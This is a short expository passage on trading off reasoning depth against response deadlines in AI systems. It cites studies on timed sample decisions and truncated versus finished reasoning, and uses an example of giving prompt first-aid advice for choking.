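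In an emergency, the system should answer at once without asking the user to choose a setting. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated decisions about laboratory samples, where a preset action replaced any late answer. With no deadline, reasoning cut the average loss from poor decisions by 79%. With a 2.1-second deadline, reasoning delivered less than half as much value as fast mode, because the late answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time. A smaller repeat did not reproduce fast mode's lead, but measuring accuracy and speed separately again overstated the benefit of reasoning.

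If the deadline is known, starting with less reasoning is better than interrupting a long attempt. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort reasoning by two open OpenAI models with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. The finished reasoning was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. A person asking how to help someone who is choking should therefore get a short, complete answer that includes advice to call an ambulance. The system can keep reasoning in the background and add to that answer, as long as it puts any correction where the person will see it.
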